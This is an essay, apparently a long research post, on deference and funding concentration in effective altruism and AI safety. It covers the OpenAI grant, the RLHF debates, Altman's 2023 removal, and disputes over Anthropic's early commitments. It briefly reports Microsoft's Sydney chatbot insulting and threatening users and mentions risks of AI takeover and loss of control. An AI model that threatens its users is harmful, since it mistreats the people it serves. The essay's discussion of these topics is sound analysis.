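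But respondents named a wider range of people than he had expected, and more of them relied on their own views. They relied less than he expected on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and on surveys of AI researchers. He was glad of this, because many of the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent answers and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it.

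The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot show how common deference is. People with their own timelines may have been more willing to respond, since having an "inside view" carries prestige in these communities. A commenter suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. The survey also had no question about how much weight respondents gave each person they deferred to, and respondents had to decide for themselves how thoroughly they must check someone else's view before it counts as their own. For example, someone who had read Cotra's forecast closely and accepted it might have named either Cotra or themselves.

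### How much the money can explain

A dominant funder has the means to influence a field whether or not anyone trusts its judgement. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that effective altruist donors gave $416 million in 2019, of which Open Philanthropy supplied about $260 million, or 62 per cent. The total is very rough. It includes a guess of $30 million for smaller donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, and it leaves out donors such as the Gates Foundation that do not give in the name of effective altruism. Later estimates are rough too. One commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that no clear line separates effective altruist funders from others, and another said that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global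 catastrophic risks.

The share is higher in AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, about 72 per cent of the money in its table. For 2026 it forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.85 billion, or 54 per cent. That billion also covers other catastrophic risks, so Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is probably lower. The table counts some money twice because funders sometimes give to each other. It also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

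A list of funders also understates how concentrated the money for AI safety is. Tallinn has long financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round for 2026, according to Manifund. However, a separate group of 12 part-time evaluators made the recommendations, so the judgement behind the money is somewhat less concentrated than a list of donors suggests.

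In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026), who advises wealthy donors, describes how this concentration affects recipients. He recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He argues that, for many grantees, no other funder could replace it if it withdrew. This is evidence of dependence rather than deference, since a director can ask that question while believing that Coefficient Giving is wrong. Lewars also says that smaller organisations usually follow the largest funders' assessments, which is closer to deference, but he gives no figures. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, because he runs an advisory business and a small fund.

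A funder's mistake can affect which research gets done even if nobody defers to the funder. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the organisation was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was still catching up. The organisation was glad that a smaller group, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making independent grants in the meantime. Even if every researcher who went without a grant during that time had known that the delay was a mistake, their work would still have gone undone.

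Members' priorities did not simply follow funding either. In 2019, global health received 44 per cent of effective altruist funding and AI received 10 per cent, but 80,000 Hours found that 6 per cent of the most engaged members worked on global poverty and 18 per cent on AI. A year later, people at a gathering of the movement's leaders thought on average that AI should get 28 per cent of all resources, counting both money and labour, when it was getting about 13. These comparisons are only a partial test of funders' influence, which probably depends more on the salaries they pay. Most global health money pays for things like bed nets and medicines abroad, so it creates few jobs for members. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that members adopt whatever cause their largest funder gives the most money.

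### Deference to Yudkowsky

Among rationalists, the usual worry is about deference to Yudkowsky. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) calls him the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI but argues that deferring to him did serious harm. Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to prevent a catastrophe put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human mind can). He blames a "distributed correlated failure", in which many people made the same mistake because they trusted the same person.

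His main evidence is his own work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. When people asked in 2016 why he was doing it, he said it would clarify which kinds of AI are possible and how to give them good values. He now wishes he had said that Yudkowsky was working on it, that it seemed interesting and that he himself knew mathematics. The explanation he gave was also true, but it made him seem to have judged independently that the research was worth doing. He sees the same thing happening with predictions of when general AI will arrive. Many people assume it will be within a decade mainly because others around them do, and a critic has no particular person's argument to answer.

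Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on LessWrong since its early days, objected that the mistakes were visible at the time. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky set out to build safe AI first, and did not worry enough that this would inspire others to try. Dai also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to believe that a small team could win such a race while doing the extra work of making its AI safe. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky overestimated how quickly research would progress, even on decision theory, and focused too much on a takeover by misaligned AI at the expense of other dangers. Dai held him partly responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote with great confidence and didn't discourage it. Dai had argued against these judgements in posts and comments, and thought that anyone planning a career on the problem could have examined them first.

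Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he had been in no position to do so when he was young and new to the field. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but he thought people could never stop deferring altogether. He also defended Yudkowsky's record, saying that Yudkowsky's writing had supplied much of the strategic thinking that made others take the danger seriously. Dai answered that explaining a problem well is a different skill from choosing a strategy. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the problem, and that people had deferred to him too much on strategy.

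Dai's distinction is useful because readers can check an explanation as they read it but may have to wait decades to learn whether a strategy was right. His objections fit poorly with the simple model of an information cascade, since everyone could read the contrary evidence on the same website. People must have missed it, found it unconvincing or given it less weight because it came from somebody less admired. Dai asked whether the cause was a halo effect, Yudkowsky's confident style or some researchers' employment at an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen said that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

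Benson-Tilsen's account of his own motives is unusually candid, but it is one person's recollection. Yudkowsky had made an identifiable judgement about strategy, and Benson-Tilsen says he followed it partly on trust. It is less clear that he would have chosen differently without that trust. A mathematically gifted person who finds decision theory interesting might well have preferred it to political campaigning anyway, and MIRI recruited people with those tastes. It is also uncertain how much a public campaign could have achieved in 2010, when few people took the danger seriously. Kokotajlo's impression that people at MIRI defer less than almost anyone in effective altruism also suggests that deference mattered less, although people can argue fiercely about decision theory while taking for granted that it is what matters.

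### Forums instead of peer review

AI safety researchers make limited use of outside reviewers, who would be less likely to make the same mistakes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field publishes much of its work on LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, or as papers not yet peer reviewed. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual academic venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

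Some of their reasons are good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI. Machine learning researchers in general now rely on unreviewed papers, and overworked reviewers have been handing their task to ChatGPT. The forums also offer quick and detailed criticism. But most of it comes from people who have read the same things, and personal ties may make it harder to disagree. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company, and a small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds much of the training for newcomers. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, which did not stop it from publishing this criticism.)

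The article's most specific example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, deference has shaped a whole research field. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who study language models, have given more mundane reasons why some of their colleagues took it up: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Researchers may also simply have found the early results promising. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the researchers had read and what other work they could have found money for. Not everyone has remained as enthusiastic, since Google DeepMind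 announced in the week the article appeared that it was pulling back from some of its own work in the area.

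## Why did effective altruists support OpenAI, and who objected?

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of AI researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would develop advanced AI and share it as widely as possible. Altman ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and Musk had grown alarmed about AI after hearing arguments like those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Musk and Altman feared that one company would own the technology, and Google had already bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that then led the field. Altman argued that if many people had AIs, they could restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nobody could stop a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

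The founders also wanted OpenAI to look like a serious rival to Google and Facebook. In an email reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk said that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what those companies were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

### Alexander's objection

Within a week Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had a large rationalist readership, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who won't test it. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers understand the danger and join him, giving him a lead he could use for testing. If he publishes his discoveries,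 Dr. Amoral can download them, and Dr. Good loses his lead. The most careless developer then sets the pace for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

Alexander granted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he thought an AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within a month or so. Then people would have almost no time to benefit from having their own copies, and nobody would have worked out how to control them. He also doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible, because competitors had overtaken Microsoft and governments can break up or regulate companies. He thought human extinction would be far worse than rich people getting better software.

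After making these arguments, Alexander deferred to the project's backers. Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel were supporting it, along with others who had read Bostrom and took the danger seriously, and Alexander hoped they knew something he didn't. Perhaps they had concluded that only a desperate gamble would let a careful team keep up. If so, he wrote, he would not question "the decisions of people smarter and better informed than I am". This was a fairly harmless way to defer, because he published his own reasoning first. Readers got both what Lewis would call his independent impression and his all-things-considered view, and could use the first without the second.

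Someone soon emailed Musk a link to the essay. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Musk in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange only in March 2024, after Musk had sued it, so for eight years outsiders debated its commitment to openness without knowing that the founders had privately agreed to loosen it.

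### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which its executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and for serious study of the policy problems ahead.

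Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended on this partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that safety research could gain legitimacy and offer better careers inside such an organisation. It also argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing the risks. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up very well.

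Open Philanthropy listed Alexander's essay among its sources, so it knew about his objection. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but after reading OpenAI's more recent statements it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with its own staff. It expected readers to ask why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field, and it gave several reasons. But it wrote that conveying its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", so donors could check only part of the reasoning behind the decision.

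Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that its view of which organisations mattered most rested "in large part" on its technical advisers. The advisers judged this correctly, but their views on whether OpenAI's leaders were trustworthy added much less than those of two outsiders would have, because they had chosen to work for those leaders. Disclosure let readers discount the advice, but it didn't give Open Philanthropy a second opinion.

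### Hoffman's two posts

Ben Hoffman, who had complained that effective altruists were being told to trust "the people we trust", responded with *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that if OpenAI's research was on the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a close competitor would leave DeepMind less time to check its work, and each lab might rush for fear that the other would. If the research was not on that path, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-term problem. Hoffman thought the second possibility was more likely. He was wrong about that, and events have made his argument about racing the more important one.

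He had discussed OpenAI with many members of the AI risk community. They often tried to make the best case for it, but he had yet to meet one who personally believed in the original plan and would say so.

The replies on LessWrong were mixed. One reader thanked him for saying what many presumably thought privately, and suggested that Musk's status made people uncomfortable about pointing out his mistakes. Another defended OpenAI as protection against a Google monopoly. Someone asked whether more people like Christiano could make the company safer from inside, and another commenter replied that good influence was possible only if everyone openly acknowledged that the original plan had not promoted long-run safety. Much of the thread turned into an argument about whether machine learning researchers regarded people worried about superintelligence as cranks.

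Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, then argued that if OpenAI hardly needed Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Hoffman was responding to people who had called the board seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 per cent of OpenAI's promised $1 billion.

Several readers objected in the comments. One, a friend of someone closely involved on both sides, accused him of treating everything as a contest for status and saw no evidence that a company with famous founders needed anyone's approval. Another couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI was serious about safety. A third pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion is not the same as having the money.

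Hoffman answered that he was worried about what newcomers would conclude a year later. Someone choosing where to work or donate would see that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI as part of its safety programme, and that the other safety groups, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had raised no clear objection. They would conclude that the experts agreed. This is close to an information cascade, with silence treated as further agreement. He also noticed that people readily credited Open Philanthropy with secret plans that would justify the grant, even when their theories contradicted one another. They were assuming that good reasons existed, as someone who defers would.

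The reader who mentioned the bank balance had a point. OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the real figures were near those bounds, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was over a fifth of the total. But Hoffman had already addressed this case, arguing that a grant large enough to matter would help expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger.

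### The researchers who joined

Besides funding, OpenAI gained credibility from the researchers who worked there. Amodei led much of its research, and Christiano ran its alignment work from 2017 to 2021. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in 2021, wrote a critical history of the period, *What just happened?* (2026). In his account, Christiano had persuaded many people that researchers could usefully study alignment in systems much like existing ones, without a new theory of intelligence, and his forecasts about the pace of AI were proving accurate. When he joined OpenAI, people took this record as evidence for the company's whole strategy, although others there were pursuing the same projects for different reasons. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and says that he and most of the company's other alignment researchers did no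 better.

Much of their work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers. Researchers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Christiano saw this as a step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. It also makes a chatbot far more pleasant to use.

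Alec Radford and Sutskever had been mainly responsible for the first GPT, but Amodei drove the move to larger language models, first GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 graphics processors. He argued that a model had to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values before anyone could properly study how to teach it those values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, agreed. He recalled that when the models didn't follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

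Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported the scaling of GPT-2, and Ngo's understanding is that he opposed aggressive scaling inside OpenAI, although one published history of the field names him among those who favoured it. Outsiders couldn't know about his opposition, and any who took his job at OpenAI as approval of larger models were deferring to an opinion he didn't hold.

By 2021 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up should be more truthful. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, with the unreliable browsing removed. Its launch in November 2022 brought billions of dollars into the field.

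Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power played a large part in his own decision to join OpenAI, though he expects that earlier recruits cared less about prestige. Once there, he trusted Altman too much. Altman argued that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would use up the available computing power gradually. Otherwise, he said, unused capacity would pile up (a "compute overhang") and someone could suddenly exploit it all. Ngo shied away from doubting Altman's sincerity. He changed his mind after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that was supposed to be the danger.

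His history relies heavily on memory and on guesses about other people's motives. He has withdrawn one accusation, that Amodei would not hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. He complains that people kept producing the opposite of what they said they wanted and that the community didn't hold them to account, but he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad overall.

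### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that it had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment.

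Christiano replied that the underlying model had also become much better, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He argued that the public had underestimated language models and that some product, probably GPT-4, would soon have corrected that. He also said Schulman's team would have built something similar without him. When the two compared estimates, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

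Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney that insulted and threatened its users. Habryka took it as a test of what a company could achieve without RLHF, and concluded that Christiano had been wrong about the alternatives. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the small model had been trained to produce answers that the same group of raters liked.

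The harder problem for Christiano is that many of the people likely to have done the work in his place had come from OpenAI or had safety motives themselves. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities with a similar system for training on feedback, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Schulman had safety motives, and Irving pushed for large language models at DeepMind after moving there from OpenAI. If a shared belief led all these people to do the same work, each could truthfully say that somebody else would have done it, even though the group as a whole could have delayed it. It is uncertain how long that delay could have been, since Google had the researchers and the money to get there eventually.

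Christiano conceded that the strongest case that safety researchers had done harm was about their help in training large language models, but he thought that case had little to do with RLHF. He and Ngo largely agree on this.

### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The public has learned very little about whether it did. Moskovitz later said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. He also noted that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

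The clearest test of the directors' power came on 17 November 2023, when four of the six removed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without the other two, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

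Sutskever and Greg Brockman had doubts about Altman by September 2017, six months after the grant. In a message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they told him that they hadn't been able to "fully trust" his judgements and asked whether building general AI was truly his main motive. In 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest.

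The directors gave few public details about why they had dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company could not function without its employees, who held a financial stake in its for-profit arm and had heard no convincing reason to give up their chief executive. Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain influence through a seat on the board, but six years later a majority of the board could not enforce its most important decision.

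### Would OpenAI have grown anyway?

Moskovitz thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, which is surely right, since it was already running. He thought that OpenAI would instead have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner, or that its first donors would have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

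One sceptic answered by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose, for illustration, that every $1 million pays for an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough. A laboratory with $105 million then has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million raises that to about 74 per cent. A grant can therefore raise the chance of a breakthrough even at an organisation that would have survived without it, provided that no other donor would have given the money instead.

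Events later in 2017 support both sides. Musk withheld money while he negotiated for control of the proposed for-profit company, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk left the board in early 2018 after what Fortune (2023) calls a power struggle. The grant's $10 million a year therefore arrived when OpenAI was short of cash, but another rich backer also came forward. OpenAI's founders had also concluded early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, which no philanthropist was offering. The grant probably made a difficult period easier and had little effect on whether OpenAI could later attract Microsoft's billions. Its value as an endorsement is harder to estimate, and Moskovitz's argument doesn't address it.

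### How much of this was deference?

Open Philanthropy mostly made its own decision about the OpenAI grant. It had considered the main objection, visited the office, consulted other organisations and written down reasons that others could dispute. It relied on its advisers for the claim that OpenAI was one of the two leading laboratories, but it would very likely have reached that conclusion without them. Conflict of interest is a more plausible criticism of the grant than deference.

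The wider community comes closer to meeting the test. Open Philanthropy had made an identifiable judgement, and Hoffman's conversations suggest that many people went along with OpenAI without believing any argument for it themselves. But if they privately thought it was a bad idea, they hadn't adopted anyone's belief and had only kept quiet, perhaps out of politeness or because they depended on the same funder. It is also unclear what they would have done otherwise. A louder protest in 2017 might have deterred some recruits, although OpenAI had been hiring excellent researchers before Open Philanthropy funded it.

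The evidence about the researchers is weakest on whether they would have acted differently without deference. Christiano and Amodei had their own arguments. Ngo says he was drawn by prestige. The people who joined WebGPT heard a reason and accepted it, which is persuasion rather than deference, even if the reason was weak. Some recruits must have decided that OpenAI was acceptable because Christiano worked there, but none of the published accounts identifies one who would otherwise have stayed away.

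### Christiano's return in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He explained his decision on LessWrong in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

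In 2017 Open Philanthropy had vouched for the values of OpenAI's leaders. Christiano, by contrast, in effect asked others not to defer to him. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Some readers thought Christiano's presence would count as an endorsement whatever he said. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, because of Christiano's influence there. He saw the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about the AI companies. Others asked about Christiano's silence after he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise it. The reader who had pressed him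 on this found his explanation reasonable.

Readers in 2026 also asked about the committee's powers, which hardly came up in the comments on Hoffman's posts. One reader quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, under which the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another doubted that the company would obey. A third pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it internally, before any release.

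Personal trust still mattered a lot. One critic, who considers technical work at OpenAI unethical, accepted Christiano's appointment because he trusted him "in particular" to resign and say why if it went badly. Another reader, who often wondered what Christiano thought about new developments, now wanted to know whose posts would be the closest substitute. The reader could think only of Geoffrey Irving, who writes much less.

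## What were Anthropic's early supporters led to expect, and what happened?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

Their reasons are only partly public. At OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to scale up language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that his team could use the lead to make them safe. OpenAI soon put GPT-3 on sale instead, and he apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Much of this comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, whom one Anthropic employee considers unreliable on the company. The founders and OpenAI also seem to have signed an agreement not to disparage each other, which may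 be why neither has said much more.

### Who paid for it

Tallinn led the first funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) listed Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Bankman-Fried led the second round, worth $580 million, about a year later. Anthropic named Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. At the time, the company had about 40 staff and had not released a model.

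Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, took no part in Anthropic's first funding round, according to Tallinn. It bought about $500 million of non-voting shares later, when Anthropic was "well on its way". Tallinn was commenting on Remmelt Ellen's *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), which, like some other accounts, counted Bankman-Fried among the people who got Anthropic started, alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz. FTX's purchase made up about 86 per cent of the second round, so FTX supplied most of Anthropic's early money without getting a vote.

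Tallinn often hears that someone worried about AI shouldn't be funding it. He answers that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists without him, perhaps on better terms. His impression is that Anthropic's founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. He thinks that money is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when the investments should return the most.

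Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or help with work that he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn said that he had also hesitated about signalling approval, and that he had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He acknowledged that investors who shared Anthropic's aims might have helped it recruit its first staff.

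His argument that others would have paid is convincing for the first round, since venture capitalists funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. It is less convincing for the second round, because investors had not yet learned from ChatGPT how much demand there was for language models, and it isn't obvious who else would have put $500 million into a company of 40 people.

The argument also has the same weakness as Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. If every safety-minded investor reasons that somebody else will pay anyway, they all pay. Tallinn accepted that this criticism is fair under one theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, doubted that the theory applies to humans, because their values and temperaments differ too much for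 one person's choice to settle another's.

Less is known about how Moskovitz decided. Ellen says Karnofsky advised him to invest. If so, the advice came from someone with close family ties to the founders, as Open Philanthropy's earlier advice on OpenAI did.

### What Amodei told people

People have long disputed whether Amodei led supporters to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would not be the first to release a model clearly better than its rivals'. Nobody has produced a document containing such a promise. The evidence consists of public statements and recollections of private ones.

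The public statements are the firmest evidence. In the 2021 funding announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to make the research advances needed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy them. He sounded more cautious in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022). He thought that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models far bigger than other organisations', or stirring up excitement about the latest advances, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". That wording allows for being slightly ahead, but few listeners would have guessed that he planned to be.

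In March 2023 Anthropic published a long statement of its views on safety. The company had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. So Anthropic did hold back in the months before ChatGPT, at some commercial cost. But in the statement it only described this decision and didn't promise to do the same with later models.

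The fullest account of a private conversation comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in late October 2022 but did not publish his account until some 17 months later. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only "second-best models" and wait for somebody else to move before catching up. The account is plausible partly because Amodei had argued for something similar at OpenAI.

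Moskovitz's evidence is harder to use because his post has since been removed, and its contents survive in other people's reports. He wrote that Amodei had led him to believe Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". A LessWrong user who saw the post before it was removed remembers Moskovitz earnestly believing that this commitment was an explicit policy.

Mikhail Samin, who published a long critique of Anthropic in 2025, reports second-hand that Singh, the FTX executive, had the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin also says that Anthropic's leadership made this promise to many people, including prospective employees, and that some of them now think Amodei broke faith with them. He doesn't name his sources, so readers can't tell how many there are or how direct their knowledge is.

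In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked pitch for Anthropic's third funding round, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One critic said that if Amodei was telling investors this while telling Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead, one of the statements must have been a lie.

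Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could hold back its best model and still be impossible to catch, because any newcomer who spent billions matching its public product would know that the company could release something better the next day. Another reader suggested that "anyone" meant new entrants, not OpenAI. The critic thought that was a strange way to read a request for a billion dollars, and doubted that investors would fund a company that planned always to sell its inferior product. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI had raised far more than that while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

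Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says he never had the impression that the company would refrain from advancing the state of the art. He looked into its strategy before he joined, and understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. His account is also first-hand. He has an obvious interest in defending his employer, but he formed this impression while he was still deciding whether to work there.

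The LessWrong user recalls other employees saying at a social event that the company had never explicitly committed to staying off the frontier, although it might have been generally trying to do so a couple of years earlier.

### Promise or plan?

Moskovitz, Gwern and Singh seem to have reached similar impressions in separate conversations, so it is unlikely that any one of them misheard. But all three were reporting the private remarks of one man. Most people in the community had not spoken to him; they heard about the policy from one another. One reader compared this to a game of telephone in which the qualifications dropped out, so that "not meaningfully" and "not before others do" became "never".

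Another reader was surprised that anyone had believed it. He wrote that hardly any commercial organisation with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a commitment for long, even if its leaders had made it sincerely. Someone replied that the idea had seemed less naive before ChatGPT, when people could still imagine the leading companies avoiding an all-out race, though this person had expected Anthropic to break the commitment.

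The explanation that fits the most evidence is that Amodei had a real plan, described it to supporters in reassuring terms, and dropped it after ChatGPT set off the race the plan was meant to avoid. That would account for the delay in releasing Claude in 2022, Gwern's recollection, and the April 2023 pitch. It would also explain how employees can truthfully say there was no commitment. It would not excuse Anthropic's failure to tell people who had relied on the plan that it had changed.

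The LessWrong user raised this in a memo to Anthropic staff. The user listed possible explanations, from supporters reading too much into careful words to Amodei lying outright, and argued that most of them had the same practical consequence. Staff had described meetings in which Amodei gave answers they found compelling to hard questions, but Moskovitz had presumably found him compelling too. If Amodei could leave an important investor with a false impression, even by accident, employees should put less weight on having felt reassured.

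Anthropic's defenders also argue that, regardless of who said what, safety research needs frontier models, because the worst dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some safety techniques work only on large ones. The company made this case in its March 2023 statement, where it admitted that such research could also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. This is a good reason to train frontier models but a much weaker reason to release them first, since the policy Gwern described would have given researchers the same models to study. Releasing them has to be justified in some other way, such as by the need for revenue or the influence a market leader has.

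### Claude 3

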